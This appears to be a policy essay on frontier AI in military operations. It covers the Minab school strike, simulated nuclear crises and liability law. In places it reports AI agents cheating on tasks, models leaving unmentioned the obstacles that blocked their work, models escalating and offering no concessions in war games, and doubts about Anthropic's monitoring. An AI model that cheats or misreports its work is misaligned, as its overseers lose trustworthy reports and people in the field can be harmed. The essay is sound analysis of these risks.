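No armed force has publicly confirmed that a frontier model misbehaved during an operation. The models may have worked well, or failures may have been kept secret or mistaken for human error. Investigators can compare a faulty model with its original only after someone notices a failure. Outsiders must rely on press reports on two American campaigns in 2026, some simulated crises, and tests of the same companies' models in civilian work.

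### Venezuela and Iran

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has said publicly what Claude was used for. It could have summarised documents weeks beforehand or helped staff follow the raid as it happened. In their later dispute over the raid, neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon is known to have said that Claude made a mistake.

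Reporters have learned much more about Iran, mostly from anonymous officials. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance while planners prepared the campaign. The American version of Maven ran partly on Claude. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) adds that senior officials credited Maven with helping to choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on the record that AI tools sifted data and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

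Accounts differ on how much of the targeting Claude did. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times account is probably safer to rely on, because American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and reporters repeating that campaign-wide figure could easily have turned it into a figure for Claude.

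In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026), former officials say that the systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. There is little evidence on accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Both findings concern older software that recognises objects in images, so they do not show how often a language model misreads an intelligence report.

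### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first morning of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The death toll is still uncertain. Iranian officials have said at least 175 people died. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, or 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. A July letter from 25 Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites reports that about 120 children died. The senators wrote that if the reported toll is right, this was the American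 military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016 and that it later gained public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's main database of targets, still labelled the building a military site in the data it passed to Central Command. Officers there used that data to create the strike coordinates.

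An analyst had noticed the change in 2019. According to reports that the senators cite, the analyst recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the entry.

Sources told CNN that commanders also had a more general warning from alerts in the military's databases, which marked intelligence on Iranian targets as badly out of date. The sources said senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets.

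Few staff remained to catch such an error. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Hegseth had cut the department's civilian-protection staff by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

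### Whether AI played a part

Investigators asked early on whether an AI model or other software had caused the error. In March, officials told the Times that this was unlikely and that the cause was probably a common human mistake. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) relays a similar account given to Semafor by former military officials and others. By autumn, Bloomberg was reporting that the inquiry had found several causes, including over-reliance on AI.

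These accounts are compatible, because people can rely too much on software that is working as designed. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It did not do so for Minab. Erfan's headline goes too far, since the findings he summarises also include old intelligence, a lack of staff and the pace of the campaign as causes.

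Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The new function suggests that Palantir could have offered such a check earlier, but not that it had promised one. An investigator would need to see the contract to know whether the staff who expected the check had reason to.

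It is also unclear whether the warnings about old data appeared in Maven. If officers saw them there and carried on, the decision was theirs. If Maven imported the target's coordinates without the warnings, the failure was partly an integration error, and Palantir would have more to explain.

No public evidence connects a language model to the choice of the school, and nobody has reported that Claude nominated it, summarised its file or answered a question about it. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site was probably on a target list long before this war. Claude might have handled the record at some point, but if it only repeated the database's label, it would have accurately summarised incorrect data. On present evidence, Minab was a failure of data and command, made worse by haste, rather than an alignment failure.

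That judgment depends on anonymous sources, some of whom may have reasons to slant their accounts. Officials who support the AI programme would like to clear it, while commanders who ignored a warning would benefit if the public blamed the software. This could reverse Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for a machine's failure, because the software would be blamed for the officers' failures.

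### Who has answered for Minab

Nobody has publicly answered for the strike on the school. Trump at first blamed Iran, but an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun.

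A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. CNN's sources said the Pentagon had also not ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts review all the evidence on a strike. In 2025 such a review had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the director of the agency that produced it later lost his job. One source called the Pentagon's conduct "damage control". An American official replied that the formal investigation replaced the usual review and needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

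The 25 senators asked for an unredacted copy of the report by 20 July. A Senate defence bill would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he hands over the investigation, according to the Associated Press (2026). In July, Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

On 20 October Hegseth said the investigation was continuing. *伊朗小学遇袭事发近8个月 美国“仍在调查”* (惠, 2026), an article from China's state news agency, cites a Bloomberg story that the investigation report was nearly complete and that the military planned to release it after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have published anything since the elections.

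In September, the United Nations mission found that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that American forces had acted recklessly (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The mission held that the building was the intended point of impact, which is different from finding that anyone knew it was a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. It is not binding, but courts that hear claims over the strike may eventually use it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that relying on such old data was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions.

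The US government has explained a similar error before. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps. The agency's director, George Tenet, told a congressional committee that year that database upkeep had suffered because staff were spread thin. Outdated data can evidently lead to fatal strikes without any AI involved, and officials can explain such errors within months if they choose to.

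### Simulated crises

Because there is so little evidence from real operations, researchers have tested models in simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a single model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could negotiate, trade, arm itself or attack. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, running each model ten times in each of three opening situations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Some runs turned into arms races, and a few ended in nuclear attacks. The version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic. Developers have since replaced all five models.

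In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

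At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, though full strategic attacks were rare. The models could choose among eight concessions, from a small gesture to complete surrender, but none chose any, even when losing badly. At most they reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 would have seemed cautious if tested only in open-ended games, where it was restrained and lost to its rivals. When a game had a deadline, it escalated sharply and won three quarters of the time.

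Payne's study had only 21 games and no human players for comparison. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game to win, since nothing in it could hurt anyone. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and responded strongly to changes in the scenario.

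No government is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear strike, so the 95 per cent figure is no guide to what would happen in a real crisis. The lack of concessions is more relevant to present uses. A planner who asks a model for six options may get six lawful ones, none of which offers the enemy a concession, and may not notice the omission. Yet Scale AI built Defense Llama partly because ordinary models kept recommending diplomacy during exercises. The same kind of model can seem too timid in one setting and too aggressive in another, so armed forces have good reason to test it in the role they intend to give it.

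### Misbehaviour in ordinary agent work

Most military users ask models for help with more routine tasks, for which civilian tests are more informative. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own tests. It records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
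| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The department uses models from three of these four companies. Google's two results show that little can be inferred about a particular version from its supplier's name. The percentages will not carry over to military work, because the scenarios presumably give agents more chances to cheat than an ordinary day does. If only one task in a hundred offered a similar chance to cheat, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would cheat about 8 times in 100,000 tasks, and one with Grok 4.7's rate about 509 times. A headquarters might catch 8 false reports by checking samples of the work, but 509 would make the tool hard to trust.

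*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is closer to the invented case of the no-strike list, because an agent that lost its connection to the list and didn't report it would be failing in the same way. OpenAI reduced these omissions substantially by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. A military deployment would benefit only if whoever configures it adds similar instructions and checks that they work there.

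In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Evidence withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

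METR did not assess military deployments, and a model that poses little risk of catastrophe can still misreport a checklist. But METR's doubts about monitoring are more serious on a classified network. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, each more capable replacement needs a new assessment.

The underlying tendencies are likely to carry over to military use, since they come from training. How often they appear will depend on the version, the standing instructions, the tools and any fine-tuning, which can have side effects. Broken connections and short deadlines in military work may bring out more of them, though they may also be easier to notice if two people check every output. Only tests on the deployed system would settle this, and the department has published none for a frontier model.

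### Why outsiders rarely hear of failures

Secrecy is the obvious reason so little is known about these failures. According to CNN's sources, Central Command has used powers meant for highly sensitive information to restrict access to even basic details of the Iran campaign, including by other parts of the military. Only a handful of officers are allowed to read the Minab interviews. Some of this secrecy protects operations, because an enemy that knew how a model fails could try to provoke the failure. But secrecy also keeps the lessons from officers who are still ordering strikes.

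No general rule yet requires the department to publish or report a frontier model's misbehaviour, although the defence bills before Congress would create places to record it. As Warren pointed out in July, the department's announcement of the May agreements offered only usage figures as evidence of success: 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents. These figures don't show how often the models' answers were wrong.

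To find out whether Claude ever handled the Minab file, an investigator would need evidence from several organisations: the intelligence agency's record of changes to the target's entry, the department's logs of prompts and answers, Palantir's record of which data Maven passed to the model, and a copy of the version that was running. In October, Palantir's technology chief said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Unless someone kept the old version, nobody can rerun it on the February data.

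Military aviation handles failure better. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs two investigations. A safety board looks for the cause to prevent similar crashes. It can promise confidentiality to witnesses, including the manufacturer's staff, and the Air Force is not allowed to use what they say to punish anyone. A separate accident board collects evidence that commanders and courts can use, and normally publishes its report. The manufacturer's engineers help examine the wreckage, even though their company may be at fault.

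The Minab inquiry has had to both find the cause and determine fault. Officers whose careers are at risk have reason to say little, and the command that ordered the strike controls what they did say. Under the Air Force's method, a separate safety board could have warned every headquarters about undated or outdated targets within weeks, leaving blame to be determined later. This method would also suit AI models because a fault from a model's training is present in every copy, including those that hospitals and banks use, much as a design fault in one aircraft may affect the whole fleet.

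The comparison with aviation has limits. A crash is obvious and leaves wreckage, while an agent's false report may leave no trace unless someone kept the logs. Aviation safety rules also cover accidents, not deliberate strikes on the wrong building, so the department would need new rules to investigate a case like Minab this way. And because safety boards keep their testimony confidential, they are better at preventing failures than at holding anyone accountable for them. The second board's public report serves that purpose, but no equivalent has been published yet for Minab.

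## Who can be held liable when people are harmed

An investigation like the one into the Minab strike can show what went wrong. Courts and governments then apply separate rules to decide who must pay or be punished. A hypothetical case makes those rules easier to compare.

Suppose an American command buys a commercial model through an integrator to summarize target files in no more than four lines. The command gives the integrator 8,000 of its old summaries, and the integrator fine-tunes the model on them. One file describes a building as a militia's weapons store, but a note on page six records that the building is now a clinic. The model leaves the note out of its summary. An analyst relies on the summary without opening the file, a commander approves a strike on the building, and nine people die. Testers later find that the original model omits such warnings from one summary in 200, and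 the fine-tuned model from one in 12.

### The state

A state answers for what its armed forces do, whatever tools they use. The fourth Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, makes a warring party responsible for all acts of its forces and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". The United States could not escape that responsibility by blaming the integrator's training, though it might try to recover money from the integrator.

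To be liable, the state must still have broken a rule. The law of war protects clinics and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A mistaken strike does not automatically breach that duty, and many governments hold that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach. If staff planned this strike days ahead, somebody could have opened the file, and a court would probably call that check feasible. The analyst's reliance on the summary would be easier to defend if a rocket launch from the building had seemed imminent and there were 90 seconds to decide. Even then, the state would have to explain why it had months to measure how often the tool left out warnings and never did.

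A state normally owes reparation to another state, not directly to the victims. After the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999, the United States paid China $28 million for the building. It also paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured, but called that payment voluntary. The families in the invented case could ask their own government to bring a claim, but no international court could hear it unless the United States consented. If the families sued the United States in their own country's courts, state immunity would probably block the case. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity even in cases about Nazi war crimes.

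### Weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties that develop or acquire a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires lawyers to review new weapons.

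Software that summarises files might be part of a new "means or method of warfare" if a command relies on it to choose targets, even though it is hardly a weapon itself. States disagree about how broadly to read that phrase. A narrow reading keeps legal reviews manageable, since a military could otherwise have to review its word processors. But the narrow reading also leaves targeting summaries unreviewed, as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably does.

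Lawyers generally accept that a significant modification calls for a new review. Here, a review of the model before fine-tuning would have found only one dropped warning in 200 summaries, so the command would have needed to test the tuned version on files like its own. If a state that is party to the protocol skipped the review, the families would still gain no right to sue, but the omission would mainly help to show that the state had not taken feasible precautions.

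### Commanders

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or in the circumstances should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

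Command responsibility is hard to apply to a software failure because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime. A model cannot commit one, and the analyst did not commit the war crime of attacking a hospital, because the Rome Statute requires intent and the analyst did not mean to attack a clinic. The commander therefore has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

The knowledge requirement is another obstacle for prosecutors. A commander who has read the test results knows that the model omits one warning in 12, but not which of hundreds of files has a faulty summary. A commander who never asked for the results knows even less, so the requirement gives commanders a reason not to ask. Prosecutors would have a stronger argument if the tool had already contributed to two strikes on clinics and the commander had kept using it unchanged. But they would then be accusing the commander of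 personal recklessness, and international courts have differed over whether recklessness is enough.

Military discipline requires less fault. American service members can be punished for negligently failing in their duties, so the analyst and the commander could face discipline if standing orders required someone to read the file. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none of them with a crime, saying that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. A prosecutor would probably treat the invented case the same way.

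### Company staff

The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. Under its statute, an engineer or executive who helps with a crime is complicit only if the help was "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Other international tribunals have convicted people who knew their help would have a substantial effect on a crime, even if they did not want it to happen.

Courts have convicted business people under that standard before. In 1946 a British military court convicted two men whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps, because they knew what the SS used it for. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it made into mustard gas.

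In the hypothetical case, the company sold a model that sometimes omits a warning. Nobody committed a war crime, so the company's staff had none to assist. They could be complicit if they knew a unit was deliberately bombing clinics and kept tuning the model that located the clinics. Engineers who work beside a command are more likely to learn of such attacks than a developer that never sees the prompts, so close support brings some legal risk as well as better monitoring.

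### Suing the American government

Victims who want compensation would turn to tort law, which lets people sue over civil wrongs such as negligence. In the United States, it is mostly state law. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some of these suits against the federal government, but it excludes claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war, claims based on officials' discretionary decisions, and claims that arise in a foreign country. If the clinic was abroad, the foreign-country exception alone would bar the families' suit against the government.

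Federal law also generally protects the analyst and the commander from personal suits over negligence in the course of their work. American soldiers cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. The military can make condolence payments to civilians, but civilians have no legal right to them. After the Kunduz attack, the military paid about $6,000 for each person killed.

These immunities protect the government and its employees. That leaves the companies as the only American defendants, and they have a defence of their own.

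### The contractor defence

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine helicopter copilot who survived a crash at sea but could not get out. The escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay his father $725,000. The justices held, by five votes to four, that a supplier sometimes cannot be held liable under state law when it has built what the government asked for. They reasoned that juries would otherwise second-guess military choices between safety and combat performance, and that suppliers would charge the government higher prices to cover the cost of liability.

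The supplier of military equipment escapes liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A general-purpose model will usually fail the first condition. The justices gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no real interest in which way the hatch opens, because no official considered it. The same is true when a command orders a commercial model by version number, because no official considered whether training would make the model drop warnings.

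The integrator has a better argument, because the command set the four-line limit and chose the 8,000 examples. But the integrator could meet both that limit and a duty to keep warnings, since "now a clinic" is only three words. In another of the Court's examples, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. State law can still require a safety feature, because the maker can provide both the feature and the specified capacity. The integrator would need to show that an official reviewed and approved how the tool handled warnings.

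Government approval could protect a supplier in other cases, such as when officials had ordered it to switch off the filter that would have prevented the harm. It could do so even if the supplier had proposed the design. The Court rejected a test that would have denied the defence to contractors who took a large part in design, because officials can still make the final judgment. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, feared that approval might amount to a "rubber stamp" from an officer who never noticed the defect. That concern is more serious for a model than for a hatch, because an officer can at least see a hatch on a drawing.

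Conformity to a specification is an awkward test for models because they fail some of the time. Koesters and Lemons, in *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, call conformance "probabilistic rather than binary". If the specification allowed one dropped warning in 100 summaries, the original model met it and the tuned one did not. But a model that met it would still drop some warnings, and the supplier could say that each of those fell within the error rate the government had accepted. An agreed error rate would help investigators, but it could also help a supplier defeat the families' claim.

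### Whether a system card is a warning

The justices added the third condition so that suppliers would not gain by hiding dangers. Without it, a company that disclosed a danger might lose the contract, while one that hid it would be safe from lawsuits. Developers often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known weaknesses. No American court appears to have decided whether a system card satisfies the third condition.

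A specific model card could probably help the developer defend itself. If the developer had reported in the card that the model dropped safety notes from one short summary in 200, and the department had received the card, the developer could argue that it gave the warning or that the government already knew. A general statement that models make mistakes would be a much weaker defense, because a command could not use it to guard against this particular danger. If the developer discovers the problem after delivery and updates a web page without telling the department, users on the classified network may never see the warning.

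The card also describes the wrong model, because the integrator in the invented case had changed it. The card's figure of one in 200 would have reassured the command when the true figure was one in 12. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* advises lawyers to read the testing methods closely, because developers often produce the results offline and may leave out other layers of the safety stack. The integrator needed to issue its own warning, but it had never run the tests. Since *Boyle* requires a supplier to disclose only the dangers it knows about, an integrator that avoids testing has less to disclose. Brennan objected that the defence would protect a contractor that missed an obvious defect. But an integrator that cannot show precise specifications fails the first condition and will not get the defence, however little it knew.

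A card can also help the people suing. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT rely on OpenAI's documents to argue that it knew the risks. OpenAI cites the same documents as evidence of testing and safeguards. The case has not reached trial. Business Law Today says that a company building on someone else's model may also have to account for the weaknesses its card describes. So if the developer's card said the model could drop details, the families could ask why the integrator never checked for this.

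### *Hencely* and suppliers in a war zone

Until this year, a supplier that failed the *Boyle* test might still have had a broader defense. Some federal appeals courts had held that contractors integrated into combat operations could not be sued under state law, even if they had disobeyed the military. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in April by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

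In 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, confronted a man walking towards a Veterans Day race. The man, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor, set off a bomb that killed five people and permanently injured Hencely. The military had approved the bomber's employment under a programme that required contractors to hire Afghans, but the Army found Fluor primarily responsible for the attack. Fluor's supervisors had let him check out tools he did not need, which he used to build the bomb, and had lost track of him for nearly an hour.

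Hencely sued under South Carolina law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law did not block the suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor allegedly did. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but had not told it to leave this employee unsupervised. The decision lets the suit continue but does not find Fluor liable. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2026) say it replaces a categorical rule with an inquiry into specific conduct.

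An AI supplier therefore does not escape liability for a defect that nobody in government chose just because the harm occurred on a battlefield. The command in the invented case ordered short summaries but did not order the integrator to drop warnings about clinics, so the families' claim resembles Hencely's. The integrator could answer that the military itself decided to strike, and the Supreme Court accepted that federal law may override a claim that really challenges a military decision. The families would have a stronger case if they challenged how the model was trained and tested rather than the commander's judgment.

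That may be hard to do at trial. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, predicted that Fluor would blame the military, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. An integrator would have good reason to do the same, arguing that the commander should have opened the file. Alito also worried that the court might have to apply Afghan law. The majority was less worried, noting that the Pentagon had told contractors in 2008 to research the laws of the countries where they work. A developer that cannot see where its model runs would struggle to follow that advice.

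Suppliers are likely to respond by asking for more written approvals and more money. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported within days of the ruling that defence contractors were poised to reconsider risk and pricing. The written approvals would also help investigators, as long as officials examined what they signed.

### *Al Shimari* and foreign victims

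Hencely is an American, but foreigners used to have another way to sue, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction over suits by foreigners for violations of international law. In 2008, Iraqis who had been prisoners at Abu Ghraib sued CACI, a company that supplied interrogators there, with 20 claims under that statute and state law. According to Just Security, only two were left by 2024, for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. A jury then awarded three men $14 million each.

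An appeals court upheld the award in March 2026. Koesters and Lemons, writing while that ruling stood, thought that similar conspiracy claims might reach companies that supply AI for targeting. Three months later, the Supreme Court ended that possibility in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), where the plaintiffs said that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped China find and persecute them for their religion. The justices held that courts may not create new grounds for suing under the statute. At most three grounds remain, all of which lawyers recognised in the 18th century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

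On 28 August the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The judges did not find that CACI had acted lawfully or that the jury had misjudged the evidence. Salah Al-Ejaili, one of the plaintiffs, said in a statement from the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), "History will show that it was the Supreme Court that denied us justice."

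The order also ended CACI's attempt to make the United States cover the judgment, because there was no longer a judgment to cover. The case therefore leaves open whether AI suppliers could make the government pay such a judgment when their contract has no indemnity.

The families of the clinic's patients therefore cannot rely on international law in an American court. *Cisco* did not abolish ordinary negligence claims, which foreigners can generally bring against an American company. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* notes that the Cisco plaintiffs are still trying to preserve their state-law claims in federal court. After the two decisions of 2026, suppliers face less risk of being sued as accomplices to a government's crimes but more risk of being sued for their own negligence.

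### Europe's product liability directive

The outcome could be different if the command belonged to a European Union country. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so the older rules still apply to models that European forces already run, unless someone substantially modifies them.

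The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but does not count information as one. It treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A developer might argue that a misleading summary is only information, like an error in an e-book. The families could reply that their complaint is about the software that left the warning out. Their reading seems better because the directive expressly covers harm that software causes when it runs.

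Several of its rules are harder on suppliers than American law is:

- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a system card would not be a defence.
- A manufacturer stays liable if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.
- A manufacturer cannot limit its liability to victims by contract.
- A third party's negligence does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the integrator could not cut its bill by blaming the analyst.
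- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the victims need only show that it was likely.

A court must ask what safety the public is entitled to expect, which is hard to judge for a tool that helps choose bombing targets. The question is easier if the supplier sold the software to protect people. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A tool for checking targets against a no-strike list would fit that description better than a general summariser.

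Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it raises the risk. Fine-tuning that makes a model drop warnings about 17 times as often raises the risk, but a developer that sells its model for fine-tuning has presumably foreseen that it would be modified. A developer that authorised the fine-tuning may also still count as in control, in which case the families could claim from both companies. The modifier can escape liability if the harm came from a part it did not change. That defence is harder to apply to a neural network than to a car with new brakes, because fine-tuning can affect every answer the network gives.

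Unlike the EU's AI Act, the directive has no military exemption. It also has no equivalent of *Boyle*. A supplier can plead that the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements, but a ministry's specification probably does not count as a legal requirement. But no court has yet applied the directive to a military model, and judges may be reluctant to examine a strike. A ministry that fine-tunes a model for its own troops may fall outside the rules because it is not engaged in commercial activity, and a developer that sells only to the American military in the United States has not placed anything on the European market.

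### Who could sue over the clinic

The table returns to the American version of the case.

| Actor | Strongest case against it | Where it succeeds or fails |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It did not take feasible steps to verify the target | Strong if there was time to open the file, but no court can hear it without American consent |
| Commander | Negligent failure in a duty | Possible under military law if orders required a check; a war crimes charge fails without intent |
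| Analyst | The same | Possible under military law; a civil suit fails |
| Integrator | It fine-tuned the model carelessly and did not test it | The best civil claim, since nobody ordered it to drop warnings |
| Developer | It designed the model badly or hid a known fault | Weak on these figures, but stronger if it concealed test results |
| Cloud provider | It hosted the model | Fails unless its service corrupted the model or the file |

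The integrator is more exposed to liability than the developer because its fine-tuning probably caused most of the omissions. At the rates found in testing, the tuned model would drop the warning from 100 of 1,200 such files and the original from six, so about 94 of the 100 omissions would probably not have happened without the fine-tuning. A civil claimant usually has to show only that something was more likely than not the cause. The integrator could still blame the command's 8,000 examples. Its best reply to the families would be that the analyst and the commander made their own decisions after reading the summary. The families could answer that the integrator sold the tool for exactly this purpose and should have expected people to rely on it. A contract clause that makes the customer responsible for checking outputs would not bind families who never signed it.

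To win, the families would also need evidence they do not have. They would first have to learn that a model had been involved, and the public has not seen even the investigation report on Minab. The logs and test results would probably be classified, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court and can end a case. Few law firms would take on such a case for clients overseas without a good chance of payment.

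American soldiers injured in the same strike would be in a stronger position. They could not sue the government, but *Hencely* lets them sue the integrator, and Congress and the press would be more likely to help them get the facts. Hencely himself had an Army report that blamed the contractor in detail.

The government could also sue the integrator if it had promised an error rate it never measured. The claim might be for breach of contract or under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly deceive the government to get paid. Koesters and Lemons warn that statements about a model's accuracy or its rate of invented answers could support a claim under the act. The act also allows an insider to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. An engineer at the integrator who knew that nobody had run the tests might therefore have both the evidence and the incentive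 that the families lack. Most of the damages, however, would go to the government, which fired the missile that hit the clinic.

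## Precedents from satellite imagery companies

No court appears to have decided a case like the clinic's, but governments have disagreed with satellite imagery companies for about 25 years. American companies have sold satellite images to armed forces and other buyers since the 1990s. As with frontier models, the military depends on the product and sometimes wants to control who else gets it. Unlike AI developers, these companies need a federal licence, and the government can order some of them to stop photographing a place or selling images of it.

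### How the licences work

Congress created the licence in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. The Commerce Department issues it, and the industry calls the power to interrupt a company's work "shutter control". The department rewrote its rules in 2020 because, as it explained in the Federal Register (2020), it wanted the United States to remain the "flag of choice" for satellite operators. The current rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sort satellites by who else sells similar data:

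- Tier 1: someone outside the American licensing system, such as a foreign company, already sells substantially the same data.
- Tier 2: only other American licensees sell it.
- Tier 3: nobody else sells it.

The US government can issue a shutter order, formally a "limited-operations directive", only for satellites in Tiers 2 and 3. Blocking an American picture achieves little if the customer can buy the same one in France. As the market grows and foreign companies catch up, satellites move to lower tiers and the government loses some of this power.

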